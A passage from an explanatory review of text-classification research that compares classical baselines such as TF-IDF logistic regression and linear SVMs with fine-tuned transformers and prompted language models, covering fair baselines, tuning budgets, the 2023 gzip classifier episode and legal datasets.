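Using short phrases as features recovers little of the transformer's lead. One of the two SVMs in the survey by Scherp and colleagues used single words, and the other used sequences of up to three words. On film-review sentences, the longer sequences raised accuracy from 76.4% to 77.4%, which closes about a tenth of the gap to BERT's 86.6%. On 20ng, R8 and R52, they slightly lowered the SVM's accuracy.

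Another approach is to mark negated words before counting. Thakar and colleagues attached "not_" to the three words after a negation, which turns the "good" in "not good, just long" into a separate word, "not_good". This crude rule also marks "just" and "long", because it stops early only at words such as "but" or "terrible". With this preparation, the SVM had an F1 of 76.2 and RoBERTa 80.3. The researchers didn't report the SVM's score without the marking, so the marking's effect is unknown. They also gave RoBERTa the marked text, with common words removed, although it was pretrained on ordinary sentences. RoBERTa's lead might have been larger on the original reviews.

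### Words the training set doesn't contain

Unlike a TF-IDF model, a transformer can use words that never occurred in the labelled training texts. This is partly because it learned about many of them in pretraining and because it splits rare words into pieces that still carry some of their meaning. Thakar and colleagues give the misspellings "delicous" and "awsome" as examples from restaurant reviews.

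Four of the models that Reusens and colleagues tested help to separate knowledge of words from knowledge of their order:

| Model | Film-review sentences (MR) | Film-review sentences (SST2) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression on pretrained word vectors | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| BiLSTM on pretrained word vectors | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa | 0.87 | 0.89 |

Pretrained vectors capture similarities between words, such as "tedious" and "dull", but add only one or two points to logistic regression. The BiLSTM also uses word order and gains another three or four. The largest gain on both datasets, 8 points on MR and 5 on SST2, comes with RoBERTa, whose whole network is pretrained, not just its word vectors. These models also differ in size and tuning, so the gains are only a rough guide. They suggest that most of the lead comes from having already learned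 how words affect each other's meaning, which a model can't learn from a few thousand labelled sentences alone.

### How many labelled texts there are

If pretraining makes up for missing examples, the lead should shrink as the training set grows. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured this with Laya, an encoder built on ModernBERT that takes a question with several possible answers, along with a text, and gives each answer a probability. They compared it with logistic regression on TF-IDF features of words and character sequences, using the same training rows and 1,065 test items. The tasks included sorting support messages by topic and judging their urgency. The table gives accuracy in percent:

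| Training rows | Laya | Logistic regression | Laya's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 21.1 |
| 564 | 79.8 | 71.3 | 8.9 |
| 1,413 | 84.8 | 81.8 | 3.8 |
| 2,818 | 86.9 | 85.9 | 0.9 |

The leads differ slightly from what you get by subtracting the scores, because the logistic regression scores are averages over five random selections of rows. At full size, the 95% interval for the lead runs from −1.5 to 3.4 points. Laya needed about 859 rows to reach 82%, and logistic regression needed about 1,451.

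Laya already scored 69.4% before any fine-tuning, which gave it a head start. The data also probably inflates logistic regression's scores at the larger training sizes. A language model wrote all the messages, and the test items came from the same generator as the training rows, so the same words are likely to appear in both. Messages from real customers would vary more, and logistic regression might need more training data to catch up.

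In one study of real emails, by contrast, logistic regression was well ahead of a small language model with few labels and slightly behind with more. Lucca (2026), in *Train After You Measure*, used 722 messages in Italian and English from one person's inbox, and committed to his hypotheses before fine-tuning any model. He fine-tuned two small language models, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights, to identify each email's type. With 50 labels, logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.68 and the smaller language model 0.49. With all 587, logistic regression scored 0.73, and the language models 0.74 and 0.77. The test set had only 135 emails, so the largest of these final gaps is four or five messages.

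Before fine-tuning, the language models were much weaker than Laya. Both had an accuracy of about 0.53, below the 0.585 from always choosing the most common email type. A pretrained model's advantage with few labels therefore seems to depend on how much of the task it can already do. On three yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email needed a reply, logistic regression had a higher average accuracy at every training size. However, it never predicted the two rarest email types, and its macro-F1 for type was 0.41, compared with 0.58 for the larger language model.

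### Long texts

A long text usually contains several clues to its label, so a mistake about one of them matters less. Suppose each sentiment word in a review suggests the correct label 70% of the time, independently of the others, and the classifier follows the majority. It is right 70% of the time with one such word, 78% with three, and 90% with nine. Interpreting each word in context therefore helps most when a text has only one or two clues.

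The leads mostly fit this account. On film-review sentences of about 20 words, RoBERTa leads by roughly 13 points. Reusens and colleagues found a lead of 6 points on full-length IMDb film reviews, and Cunha and colleagues found a lead of 3 points on whole Yelp reviews. One exception is WebKB, a set of university web pages, where RoBERTa leads by 11.6 points even though the pages are long.

Long texts can also put a transformer at a disadvantage because its input length is limited. This contributed to BERT's deficit on the European Court of Human Rights cases, and probably to RoBERTa's on 20 Newsgroups.

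### Unfamiliar vocabulary and very large label sets

Pretraining should help less when the texts use words or a language that were rare in it. Technical English alone doesn't seem to remove the lead, since RoBERTa is about 5 points ahead on medical abstracts. A language with less coverage in pretraining may be harder for transformers. Molla, Fahim and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Model Approach to English-Bangla Sentiment Classification*, studied reviews of four Bangladeshi government banking apps, about a fifth of them in Bangla. A linear SVM had a weighted F1 of 0.804 (95% interval 0.781 to 0.829). XLM-RoBERTa, a version of RoBERTa pretrained on about 100 languages, had 0.793 after fine-tuning (0.772 to 0.818). The two intervals mostly overlap.

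The researchers attribute the result to the size of the training set, 2,957 texts, which they consider too small for a large transformer to adapt. But they fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on a sample of only 1,200 texts, while the SVM learned from all 2,957.

The evidence that Bangla was the obstacle is also weaker than it looks, because the reported language gap probably belongs to the model before fine-tuning. Molla and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model had an accuracy of 0.715 on English and 0.554 on Bangla, and suggest that Bangla words break into more pieces than English words do, and less meaningful ones. With four English reviews for every Bangla one, those accuracies average to 0.683. This matches the overall accuracy they give for XLM-RoBERTa before their fine-tuning, not the 0.769 they give for the fine-tuned model. The paper also gives no separate Bangla score for the SVM, which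 might have been just as inaccurate on those reviews.

The lead can also vanish when there are thousands of labels. EconBiz is a collection of economics papers, each tagged with about four of 5,661 subject labels. Scherp and colleagues report an F1, calculated for each paper and then averaged, of 45.4 for a simple neural network on TF-IDF features and 42.1 for BERT. Most of the labels are rare, and the researchers suggest that a model trained from scratch may fit such a distribution more easily. BERT leads the same network by 54.2 to 40.1 on Reddit comments that people labelled using 27 emotion categories.

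### What the lead costs

Cunha and colleagues timed training and testing together on one computer with a graphics processor. BERT-sized transformers took 14 times as long as the classical models on average. The large language models took 590 times as long as the classical models and 8.5 times as long as the smaller transformers.

How much slower transformers are than classical models depends heavily on the size of the dataset. On MPQA, a set of very short phrases, RoBERTa took 530 times as long as the SVM, but that was only about five minutes compared with less than a second. The difference matters more in practice on MEDLINE, which has 860,424 texts. One round of training and testing there took 44 minutes for the SVM, 16 hours for RoBERTa and four days for Llama 3.1. The researchers estimate emissions of 1.2 to 6.5 kg of carbon dioxide for the classical models over the whole study, and about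 170 kg for each large language model.

Users train a classifier once but run it on every text. In the email study, Lucca measured 0.7 milliseconds per question for logistic regression, 306 for the smaller language model and 1,681 for the larger one. Even the slowest may be acceptable for a single inbox, but classifying a million texts a day at 1.7 seconds each would keep about 20 graphics processors of the type he used constantly busy.

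### Where large language models stand

Fine-tuned large language models now have the highest scores on most of these datasets. The abstract of the paper by Cunha and colleagues reports that they lead classical models by 7.1% on average and smaller transformers by 1.9%. The gaps are larger in the paper's results table, where the best large language model on each dataset leads the best classical model by an average of 11.1 points and the best smaller transformer by 3.3. The paper doesn't explain how it calculated its averages, and expressing the gaps as percentages of the lower score would widen the discrepancy. Little of the lead over classical models comes from choosing the best of five language models, since Llama 3.1 alone leads the best classical model by 10.7 points. Some of the advantage may be spurious, because the test texts of well-known datasets may have been in the language models'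 pretraining data, as Scherp and colleagues warn.

Prompted models compare less well with trained ones when there are plenty of labelled texts. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.874 for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, 0.864 for a linear SVM and 0.459 for the best prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The trained models learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the prompted ones had at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories, which included "Miscellaneous" and "Internal Project". Nobody could apply such labels reliably from their names alone, so most of the gap is probably due to the information the prompted models lacked.

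The gap is much smaller on categories with clearer names. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) compared fine-tuned encoders with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on film reviews, news topics and encyclopedia entries. The encoders were competitive and often better, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost. Both language models are now well behind the best available.

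In a broader and more recent test, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026) replaced the models in 24 papers from language-processing conferences with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every answer offered in a question. Jev had only a prompt based on each paper's definitions. It matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had learned from the paper's own labelled data. Similar models from three other companies gave much the same pattern.

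Jev fell short most often because annotators followed a labelling rule that wasn't clear from the label's name. In one hate-speech dataset, the annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups and the supremacy of the writer's own group. Jev applied the label's literal meaning and assigned it to 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150. A fine-tuned model can learn such a rule from labelled examples.

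Šuppa and Kopčan also measured how much of the gap between the prompted Jev and the published methods they could close with 500 labelled training texts and a validation set. Fine-tuned encoders such as RoBERTa closed a median of 59% of the gap. Using the labels to rewrite Jev's questions and calibrate its answers closed 72%, and fine-tuning an open language model with 27 billion weights closed 97%.

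## Which baselines make a fair comparison?

Whether a baseline is fair depends on the claim being tested. To show that a task isn't trivial, researchers need a model that ignores most or all of the text, such as one that always predicts the most common label. To show that a transformer is worth its extra compute, they need the best model that runs on little compute, because that is what a user would otherwise run. To attribute an improvement to one component, such as pretraining, they need a model that differs from their own only in that component.

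In *REFORMS*, a checklist for studies that use machine learning as scientific evidence, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) also link the choice of models to a study's claim. If the claim is about how well certain features predict an outcome, they suggest that many types of model may be appropriate, with accuracy as the main criterion. If it is about practical use, the model may also have to be interpretable. They warn that a baseline may be "weak" if researchers used a different method to select it than to select their own model.

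Researchers can also inherit weak baselines by copying an earlier experimental design without questioning its comparisons. Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley (2023), in *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning*, include the choice of baselines among 41 design decisions that can lead to false conclusions. They cite evidence that many deep learning papers compared new networks only with other networks, even though simpler methods performed at least as well.

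### From a constant guess to a language model

The usual baselines can be put in order, roughly by how much information each one has:

| Baseline | What it can use | What a higher score from another model suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | Class sizes | The model learned something from its input |
| Text length or metadata | Word count, author, date | The wording of the text helps |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | Individual words | Something beyond single words helps |
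| The same model on word and character n-grams | Short phrases and parts of words | Something beyond phrases and spelling helps |
| Gradient boosting on dense features | Combinations of features | Such combinations don't explain the whole gain |
| Logistic regression on frozen embeddings | Pretraining, without adjustment | Adjusting the pretrained network helps |
| Fine-tuned BERT or RoBERTa | Pretraining, adjusted to the task | The new model improves on an ordinary encoder |
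| Prompted language model | A task description, perhaps a few examples | Labelled training texts are worth collecting |

A constant guess takes almost no computation, and its score can be surprisingly high. If 90% of the texts are positive, always answering "positive" gives an F1 of 0.95 for that class. A model that uses only length or metadata takes little more computation, and an unexpectedly high score from it can also indicate flawed data.

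N-grams are sequences of neighbouring words or characters. Character n-grams help a linear model handle misspellings. "Delicous", for example, shares four of its six three-letter sequences with "delicious". An encoder that beats single-word TF-IDF on messy customer reviews may owe part of its lead to this kind of overlap, and without a character n-gram baseline that part looks like an advantage of pretraining.

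Boosting belongs in the set when there are dense features, such as prices or message lengths.

To build a frozen-embedding baseline, researchers run each text through a pretrained network once and train a logistic regression on the resulting vectors. The gap in performance between this model and a fine-tuned version of the same network measures what fine-tuning adds. If the vectors come from a different network, the two models also differ in pretraining, so the comparison no longer isolates the effect of fine-tuning.

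A prompted language model needs the same label definitions that the annotators had, or its score partly reflects missing instructions.

### Why the gap doesn't isolate the transformer

Papers often treat a win over logistic regression as evidence for the transformer architecture, the layers that mix information between tokens. The argument against this has four steps:

1. On MR, the collection of film-review sentences, BERT has an accuracy of 86.6% and logistic regression on TF-IDF has 76.3%.
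2. The models differ in at least four respects: the form of the input, pretraining, the number of adjustable weights and the training method.
3. Any of these differences could raise accuracy, either alone or only in combination with another.
4. The 10-point gap is therefore their joint effect, and nobody can credit it to the architecture without further comparisons.

The first step is enough to support a claim that a fine-tuned BERT gives users better labels. The remaining steps matter when a paper also explains why the labels are better.

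Scherp and colleagues list enough other models on MR to separate some of the causes. The first row of this table assumes two classes of equal size:

| Model | Accuracy (%) | BERT's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 50.0 | 36.6 |
| XGBoost on TF-IDF | 64.5 | 22.1 |
| Logistic regression on TF-IDF | 76.3 | 10.3 |
| Linear SVM on TF-IDF | 76.4 | 10.2 |
| Network with one hidden layer, on TF-IDF | 76.3 | 10.3 |
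| The same network on pretrained word vectors | 76.0 | 10.6 |
| BiLSTM on pretrained word vectors | 77.7 | 8.9 |
| Best convolutional network | 81.5 | 5.1 |
| DistilBERT | 85.1 | 1.5 |
| RoBERTa | 88.7 | −2.1 |

The network with one hidden layer can represent combinations of words, but on the same TF-IDF input it does no better than logistic regression, so extra capacity alone doesn't explain BERT's lead. Pretrained word vectors don't help this network either.

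Word order helps more, though how much varies by study. Convolutional networks, which look for patterns in short stretches of text, score from 77.8% to 81.5%. Two studies that both used GloVe pretrained word vectors got 77.8% and 81.0%, so differences in implementation matter about as much as moving from word counts to word order.

The remaining 5 points come from switching to BERT, which differs from the convolutional networks in architecture, size and extent of pretraining. Size probably contributes little. DistilBERT has 40% fewer weights than BERT and scores 1.5 points lower, while BERT-large has about three times as many weights as BERT and scores 1.6 points higher. Pretraining matters at least somewhat, since RoBERTa scores 2.1 points higher than BERT with nearly the same architecture but an improved pretraining procedure.

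Two more models would help separate the effects of architecture and pretraining. One is a transformer of BERT's size that starts from random weights and learns only from the labelled sentences. The other is a pretrained network of a different type, such as ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018. The survey gives no MR score for either.

Even with both, researchers might not be able to divide the 10 points neatly, because the benefit of each ingredient may depend on the other. A transformer without pretraining could do worse than logistic regression on 7,108 training sentences, and pretraining may not help much in a network too small to retain much of what it learned.

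The table also shows how much BERT's reported advantage depends on the choice of baseline. With the same BERT score, a paper could accurately report that BERT beats a classical model by 22 points if the baseline is XGBoost, or by 10 if it is a linear SVM.

### Senators' tweets

*Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* (Melnyk, Dolny and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. Two political scientists labelled about 4,000 tweets by US senators as describing a problem, presenting a solution, or neither. Logistic regression had a macro-F1 of 0.44 and XGBoost 0.42. BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on tweets, scored about 0.80.

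Melnyk and colleagues conclude that transformers "substantially outperform classical machine-learning baselines". But their two classical models received only the year and a number identifying the senator, while BERTweet received only the text of the tweets. They acknowledge this difference and also conclude that the text carries information about the label, which the comparison does support.

For that purpose, metadata is a good baseline. Random guessing in proportion to the class sizes would give a macro-F1 of about 0.33, so the year and the senator carry a little information. They might carry more than the scores suggest if the models received the senator's number as a single column, because logistic regression would then have treated senator 40 as halfway between senators 30 and 50, which is meaningless. One expert's labels scored against the other's give a macro-F1 of 0.89, which serves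 as an upper reference point.

The missing baseline is logistic regression on the TF-IDF features of the tweets. Its score is hard to guess, because on the tweets that Cunha and colleagues used, the gap between classical models and encoders depended heavily on the encoder.

Melnyk and colleagues also ran a frozen-embedding baseline by accident. Their first program used a library that left the pretrained weights unchanged, so only the final layer learned from the tweets. They tried several learning rates and dropout settings, but this version never matched the fine-tuned one, they suspect partly because of the frozen weights. They don't report its scores, which would have given a rough idea of how much fine-tuning added.

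The study's prompted model, which the paper calls GPT-4.0, had an accuracy of 65.8% and a macro-F1 of 0.48. The prompt put the model at a disadvantage because its third option, "Political", was for political tweets without a clear focus on problems or solutions, while the annotators' third category also included birthday wishes and greetings.

The macro-F1 of 0.48 is also probably too low. If the test set has roughly the same class sizes as the training set, that score over three classes allows a weighted F1 of at most 0.58, but the reported weighted F1 is 0.65. Averaging over four categories, one of them empty, would explain the mismatch, and the macro-F1 over the three real classes would then be about 0.64.

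### Mental-health interviews

In *From Baselines to Preferences* (Arcan, 2026), both the baselines and the transformers used the text. The data came from 189 interviews in which people talked to a virtual interviewer that a human secretly operated. The models assigned one of four labels that combined signs of anxiety and depression. Arcan cut the interviews into passages, tried six passage lengths, and compared each model's best macro-F1. XGBoost on TF-IDF scored 0.338 and BERT scored 0.344. Adjusting BERT's confidence scores with temperature scaling raised its result to 0.352.

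Arcan concludes that a well-tuned encoder has a modest edge over classical models that use word counts. However, the only such model in the paper is XGBoost, which linear models usually beat on word counts. BERT leads XGBoost by only 0.7 points, so a slightly better baseline would erase the lead. Passage length had a larger effect, moving XGBoost's score by 3.5 points. BERT was ahead at five of the six lengths, and XGBoost was ahead by a point at the longest.

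The paper doesn't include a constant guess, but its results make it possible to work one out. Suppose there are k labels and a model always gives the same one, which is correct for a share p of the texts. Its F1 is 2p/(1 + p) for that label and zero for the others, so

macro-F1 = (1/k) × 2p/(1 + p)

At the longest passage length, DistilBERT has a macro-F1 of 0.187 and a weighted F1 of 0.444. With four labels, a classifier that always predicted the same label would get both scores if 59.5% of the passages had that label, so DistilBERT evidently predicted the same label for every passage. XGBoost and BERT score about 15 points higher, so they did learn something from the interviews.

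The same check also changes the interpretation of Arcan's results for large language models trained with KTO, a method that learns from examples marked as desirable or undesirable. The best KTO F1 score was 0.120 in every configuration, with a macro-recall of exactly 0.25. A model that always gives the same one of four labels would have this recall, and the F1 and precision match those of always choosing a label that covers 31.6% of the passages. Arcan attributes the result to limitations of the method, but if the table had included a constant guess, readers would have seen that training had failed.

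### The gzip episode

In 2023 a classifier with no neural network and no training appeared to beat BERT. Its researchers first described it in a preprint, *Less is More* (2022). The classifier relies on gzip, a common program for compressing files, which saves space by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones. Two texts that share many phrases therefore take up little more space together than one of them does alone. If C is the length after compression, the distance between texts x and y is

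(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

Suppose two reviews each compress to 100 bytes. Their distance is 0.3 if they compress to 130 bytes when joined, and 0.9 if they have little in common and the joined text compresses to 190 bytes. To label a new text, the program finds the k nearest training texts and takes their most common label.

The researchers reported that this method beat every model they tested, including BERT, on five datasets that differed from BERT's training text. Three were news collections in Kinyarwanda, Kirundi and Swahili. Within days, the code had more than 1,500 stars on GitHub.

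The error was in the scoring. The researchers used k = 2, and the two nearest texts often had different labels, which produced a tie. A real classifier has to break the tie without knowing the correct label, but their program counted the text as correct if either label was right. Sinai (2023), who wrote his own version of the method, notes that the original code mixed prediction with scoring, which made the error hard to see.

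Ken Schutte, who pointed out the problem on his blog, also questioned the choice of k = 2, as Ericsson (2023) explains in *Low-Resource Text Classification*. If the two nearest texts have the same label, k = 1 gives the same answer. If their labels differ, the natural choice is the label of the nearer text, which is also the answer for k = 1.

Opitz (2023), in *Gzip versus bag-of-words for text classification*, recalculated the scores as if a coin toss had settled each tie. On 20 Newsgroups, accuracy fell from 68.5% to 56.3%. These two figures imply that both neighbours had the right label for 44% of the posts and exactly one did for another 24%. The original scoring counted all of that 24% as correct, whereas a coin toss gets half of it. The table gives accuracy in percent:

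| Dataset | gzip, original scoring | gzip, corrected | BERT | Linear SVM on TF-IDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 68.5 | 56.3 | 86.8 | 85.3 |
| Kinyarwanda news | 89.1 | 82.8 | 83.8 | 88.9 |
| Kirundi news | 90.5 | 80.7 | 87.9 | 89.9 |
| Swahili news | 92.7 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
| Ohsumed | 48.4 | 33.1 | 74.1 | 68.1 |
| R8 | 95.4 | 90.5 | 98.2 | 97.4 |
| R52 | 89.2 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 94.9 |
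| Mean | 82.0 | 73.0 | 88.1 | 87.8 |

gzip beats BERT on all three African-language datasets with the original scoring, but loses on all three after the correction, and still loses with k = 1. Opitz left a Filipino dataset out of the mean because its training and test texts appear to be identical, so a search for the nearest training text would find the test text itself.

Opitz then tested whether compression itself improved accuracy. He kept the nearest-neighbour procedure but replaced the gzip distance with a simpler one based on how many words two texts share. Mean accuracy was 74.4% with shared words and 73.0% with gzip, and shared words did better on five of the seven datasets.

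The linear SVM in the last column used default settings and came within 0.3 points of BERT on average. It beat BERT on the three African-language datasets, but BERT is a weak baseline there because it was pretrained on English text. The SVM also did well with few labelled texts, where gzip had seemed most promising. With five Kinyarwanda examples per class, the SVM scored 46.1%, compared with 34.0% for gzip with k = 1 and 24.0% for BERT.

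Ericsson still saw some value in gzip as a simple baseline that needs no graphics processor, pretraining or tuning. A linear SVM with default settings needs none of these either, and it is much faster. With 100 examples per class from DBpedia, a collection of encyclopedia entries, gzip took almost 16 hours to label the test set, while the SVM took two seconds, not counting training.

A similar exchange had taken place two decades earlier. Benedetto and colleagues proposed a gzip-based text classifier in 2002, according to *Low-Resource Fast Text Classification Based on Intra-Class and Inter-Class Distance Calculation* (2024). In reply, *Extended Comment on Language Trees and Zipping* compared compression on 20 Newsgroups with Naive Bayes, a simple classifier based on how often each word occurs in each topic. The comment describes Naive Bayes as over three times more accurate and 17 times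 faster than compression.

Compression methods have improved since 2023, but they still trail the simple linear SVM baseline. The survey by Scherp and colleagues gives the accuracy of the 2024 paper's compression method on four datasets. The method scores below the linear SVM on all four, by 1 point on R8 and by 24 on ohsumed.

### Are classical baselines a ritual?

Many recent papers leave out classical models, which Scherp and colleagues write that researchers have "largely ignored". One argument for leaving them out is that fine-tuned encoders lead on most datasets, so another win over logistic regression adds little new information. A 10-point lead over a model that few researchers would now choose can also make a minor improvement look important. On this view, papers include classical models in results tables out of habit, and should use the space for strong encoders and current language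 models.

The objection is sound when a paper proposes a new kind of transformer. The new model has to outperform ordinary transformers, and beating logistic regression isn't enough. Scherp and colleagues also criticize some papers for leaving out BERT once an earlier method has slightly outperformed it. Readers then can't tell whether the newest method is also only slightly better than BERT.

But leaving out the simple models has misled researchers before. TextGCN, a neural network that represents a collection of texts as a graph of linked words and documents, inspired a long series of similar models. Logistic regression on TF-IDF is more accurate than TextGCN on four of the survey's five datasets, with a lead of almost 5 points on ohsumed. Researchers who compared each new graph model only with earlier ones could report steady progress even if none of the models was more accurate than logistic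 regression.

A strong encoder can also perform badly in an experiment, as RoBERTa did in the failed runs that Reusens and colleagues reported. Without a simpler model's score, a disappointing result might look like evidence that the task is hard, and running a simpler model takes little effort. Scherp and colleagues recommend against omitting simple baselines, such as an SVM, a network with one or more hidden layers, and BERT.

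## How should each side be tuned?

Logistic regression's score can vary by several points depending on its penalty, features and treatment of rare classes, and a fine-tuned encoder's score can vary even more. Tuning means choosing these settings on the validation set, and each combination researchers try is a trial. A comparison is hard to interpret if one model had more tuning than the other, but "equal tuning" has at least three meanings.

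### Three meanings of equal tuning

| Meaning | What each model gets | Which model it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Equal trials | The same number of combinations | The slower one, because its trials use more computing time |
| Equal computing time | The same number of hours | The faster one, because it fits in more trials |
| Tuning until gains stop | As many trials as it can use | The one with the highest possible score, whatever it costs |

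A faster model can get far more trials if both sides are given equal tuning time rather than an equal number of trials. On a set of human-rights cases, Lin and colleagues searched 12 combinations of settings for BERT, which took 5 hours and 8 minutes including the final training. Their linear SVM trained in 28 seconds, so in the same time it could try about 660 combinations instead of 12.

In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) showed that the tuning budget can decide which model wins. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression and a convolutional network, classifying sentences from film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy for budgets of up to about 10 trials, and the convolutional network did for larger ones. A researcher who ran five trials per model would probably report the opposite result from one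 who ran 50, even though both had tuned the two models equally.

They also found that the best input depended on computing time. On film-review sentences with two classes, they gave one classifier three kinds of input: fixed word vectors, vectors from the pretrained network ELMo with its weights frozen, and vectors from ELMo with fine-tuning. The fixed word vectors did best with less than two hours of computing, frozen ELMo did best with between about six hours and a day, and fine-tuned ELMo did best with ten days.

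The best way to tune each side depends on the claim. Tuning each model until its score stops improving suits a claim about the highest score a model can reach. Giving each model equal tuning time suits a claim about what a user with one computer and one afternoon should run. Giving each model the same number of trials is the easiest method to report but has the weakest justification, because a trial can take a second for one model and an hour for another.

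### The expected best score

Researchers don't have to pick a single budget. From the trials they have already run, they can estimate the best score they would have found with fewer. Sort the B validation scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. If there are no ties, the formula of Dodge and colleagues is

expected best of n trials = Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

A trial drawn at random from the B results scores vᵢ or less with probability i/B, so n draws all score vᵢ or less with probability (i/B)ⁿ. Subtracting the probability that they all score below vᵢ leaves the probability that vᵢ is the best of the n.

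Suppose four trials of logistic regression give F1 scores of 0.72, 0.73, 0.74 and 0.75, and four trials of a transformer give 0.40, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.80. For n = 2, the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, so the transformer's expected best score is

(0.40 + 3 × 0.66 + 5 × 0.76 + 7 × 0.80)/16 = 0.736

| Trials | Logistic regression | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.735 | 0.655 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 0.736 |
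| 3 | 0.744 | 0.767 |
| 4 | 0.746 | 0.780 |

Logistic regression is ahead with one or two tuning trials, and the transformer is ahead with three or four. An ordinary results table would give only the best scores, 0.75 and 0.80, and would omit that one transformer trial in four failed.

The last row is lower than those best scores because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn more than once. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is biased and tends to be too low. Their unbiased alternative averages over sets of different trials. In the example, each model's four trials form six pairs, and the better score in each pair averages 0.743 for logistic regression and 0.763 for the transformer. With only four trials, the choice of formula changes which model scores higher at n = 2.

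Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased estimate varies more from one search to the next. In their simulations, the original formula was closer to the true value on average. They also ran 100 trials each of a convolutional network and a simpler linear model, then repeatedly drew between 15 and 30 of them. The unbiased formula ranked the weaker model higher more often than the original did. When n equals B, the unbiased formula returns the highest score found, which is what most papers report, so the result is also evidence against that practice. With all 100 trials, the two formulas give nearly the same results.

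The formula assumes that researchers drew the settings at random, so it doesn't apply if they used the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. It also can't predict what further trials would have found. Using it requires a record of the search, which researchers seldom kept. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, and none reported everything they recommend. They estimated that matching one published result by random search would take about 18 days on a graphics processor, computing time that the original paper didn't mention.

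### What to tune in a linear model

The first setting to tune is the penalty setting, C. Reusens and colleagues searched seven values from 0.001 to 1,000. If the best value is the largest or smallest tried, the search should go further in that direction.

The features matter too. Scherp and colleagues raised their SVM's accuracy on ohsumed, the medical abstracts, from 67.4% to 69.3% by adding sequences of two and three words, though such phrases don't help on every dataset. Limiting the vocabulary saves memory but can lower scores when there are many specialised labels. On a set of European Union laws with 100 labels, Chalkidis and colleagues kept at most 40,000 terms, and their SVM had a macro-F1 of 51.4. Lin and colleagues, who re-examined their legal comparison, kept all 147,465 single words and got 55.4 without any search. The two SVMs also differed in other ways, so the vocabulary limit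 may not account for the whole gap.

Class weights change how much each mistake counts in training. With 900 negative and 100 positive texts, scikit-learn's "balanced" option multiplies the loss by 0.56 for each negative text and 5 for each positive one, so the two classes have equal total weight. This usually helps macro-F1, where a rare class counts as much as a common one. Reusens and colleagues used balanced weights for logistic regression and SVMs but list none for RoBERTa, which may have contributed to its failed runs on some of the unbalanced datasets.

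Stop words are common words such as "the" and "of", which many researchers delete before counting. Standard lists often also include "not", which matters in reviews, and "who", "where" and "when", which matter when classifying questions. Reusens and colleagues removed stop words for the classical models and gave the neural networks the original text. Dodge and colleagues (2019) included stop-word removal among the settings they searched when tuning logistic regression, which is safer because stop words are then removed only if that improves performance on the validation set.

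### What to tune in gradient boosting

In gradient boosting, the learning rate, the number of trees and their depth have to be tuned together. The learning rate scales down each tree's contribution. At a rate of 0.0001, ten trees barely change the errors, so every tree is fitted to almost the same errors and the total is little better than a single tree. At a rate of 0.1, ten thousand trees may fit the training texts almost perfectly and do worse on new ones. A common solution is to fix a fairly low rate and stop adding trees when the validation score stops improving.

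Reusens and colleagues allowed at most 30 trials per seed for every model. That was enough to cover all the possible combinations of settings for logistic regression, which had seven, and RoBERTa, which had six. But it could cover only a small part of the combinations for XGBoost, whose four learning rates, five depths and four numbers of trees make 80 combinations even before its other two settings are counted.

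### What to tune in a transformer

The learning rate is usually the most important setting here too, although it now means how far each training step moves the weights. If it is too high, fine-tuning can destroy what the network learned in pretraining, and if it is too low, the network may not adapt to the task in the few passes over the data (epochs) that researchers normally allow.

The seed fixes the random starting weights of the new classification layer and the order of the training texts. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured how much each setting contributed to differences in accuracy across five datasets, three of them text tasks. The learning rate accounted for 24% to 32% of these differences on average, and the seed for 16% to 28%. A researcher who runs ten seeds and reports the best has therefore tuned the model a good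 deal. Logistic regression can't be tuned this way, because its training has a single best solution and reaches practically the same weights every time.

In the legal comparison, input length mattered more than all the settings in the search, but it is easy to overlook because it looks like a technical limit.

### Six legal datasets

Chalkidis and colleagues had concentrated on transformers in 2022 and reported neither training time nor size for their linear SVM. Lin and colleagues looked again at their scores and found the SVM competitive on four of the six datasets. They then trained their own models. The table gives micro-F1, which pools the counts over all labels:

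| Dataset | Average words | SVM, 2022 | SVM, tuned thresholds | BERT, ordinary run | BERT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECtHR (A), human-rights cases, violations found | 1,662 | 64.5 | 68.6 | 61.9 | 71.2 |
| ECtHR (B), the same cases, violations alleged | 1,662 | 74.6 | 76.1 | 69.8 | 79.7 |
| SCOTUS, US Supreme Court opinions | 6,860 | 78.2 | 78.9 | 67.1 | 68.3 |
| EUR-LEX, European Union laws | 1,204 | 71.3 | 74.7 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
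| LEDGAR, contract clauses | 113 | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.0 | 87.6 |
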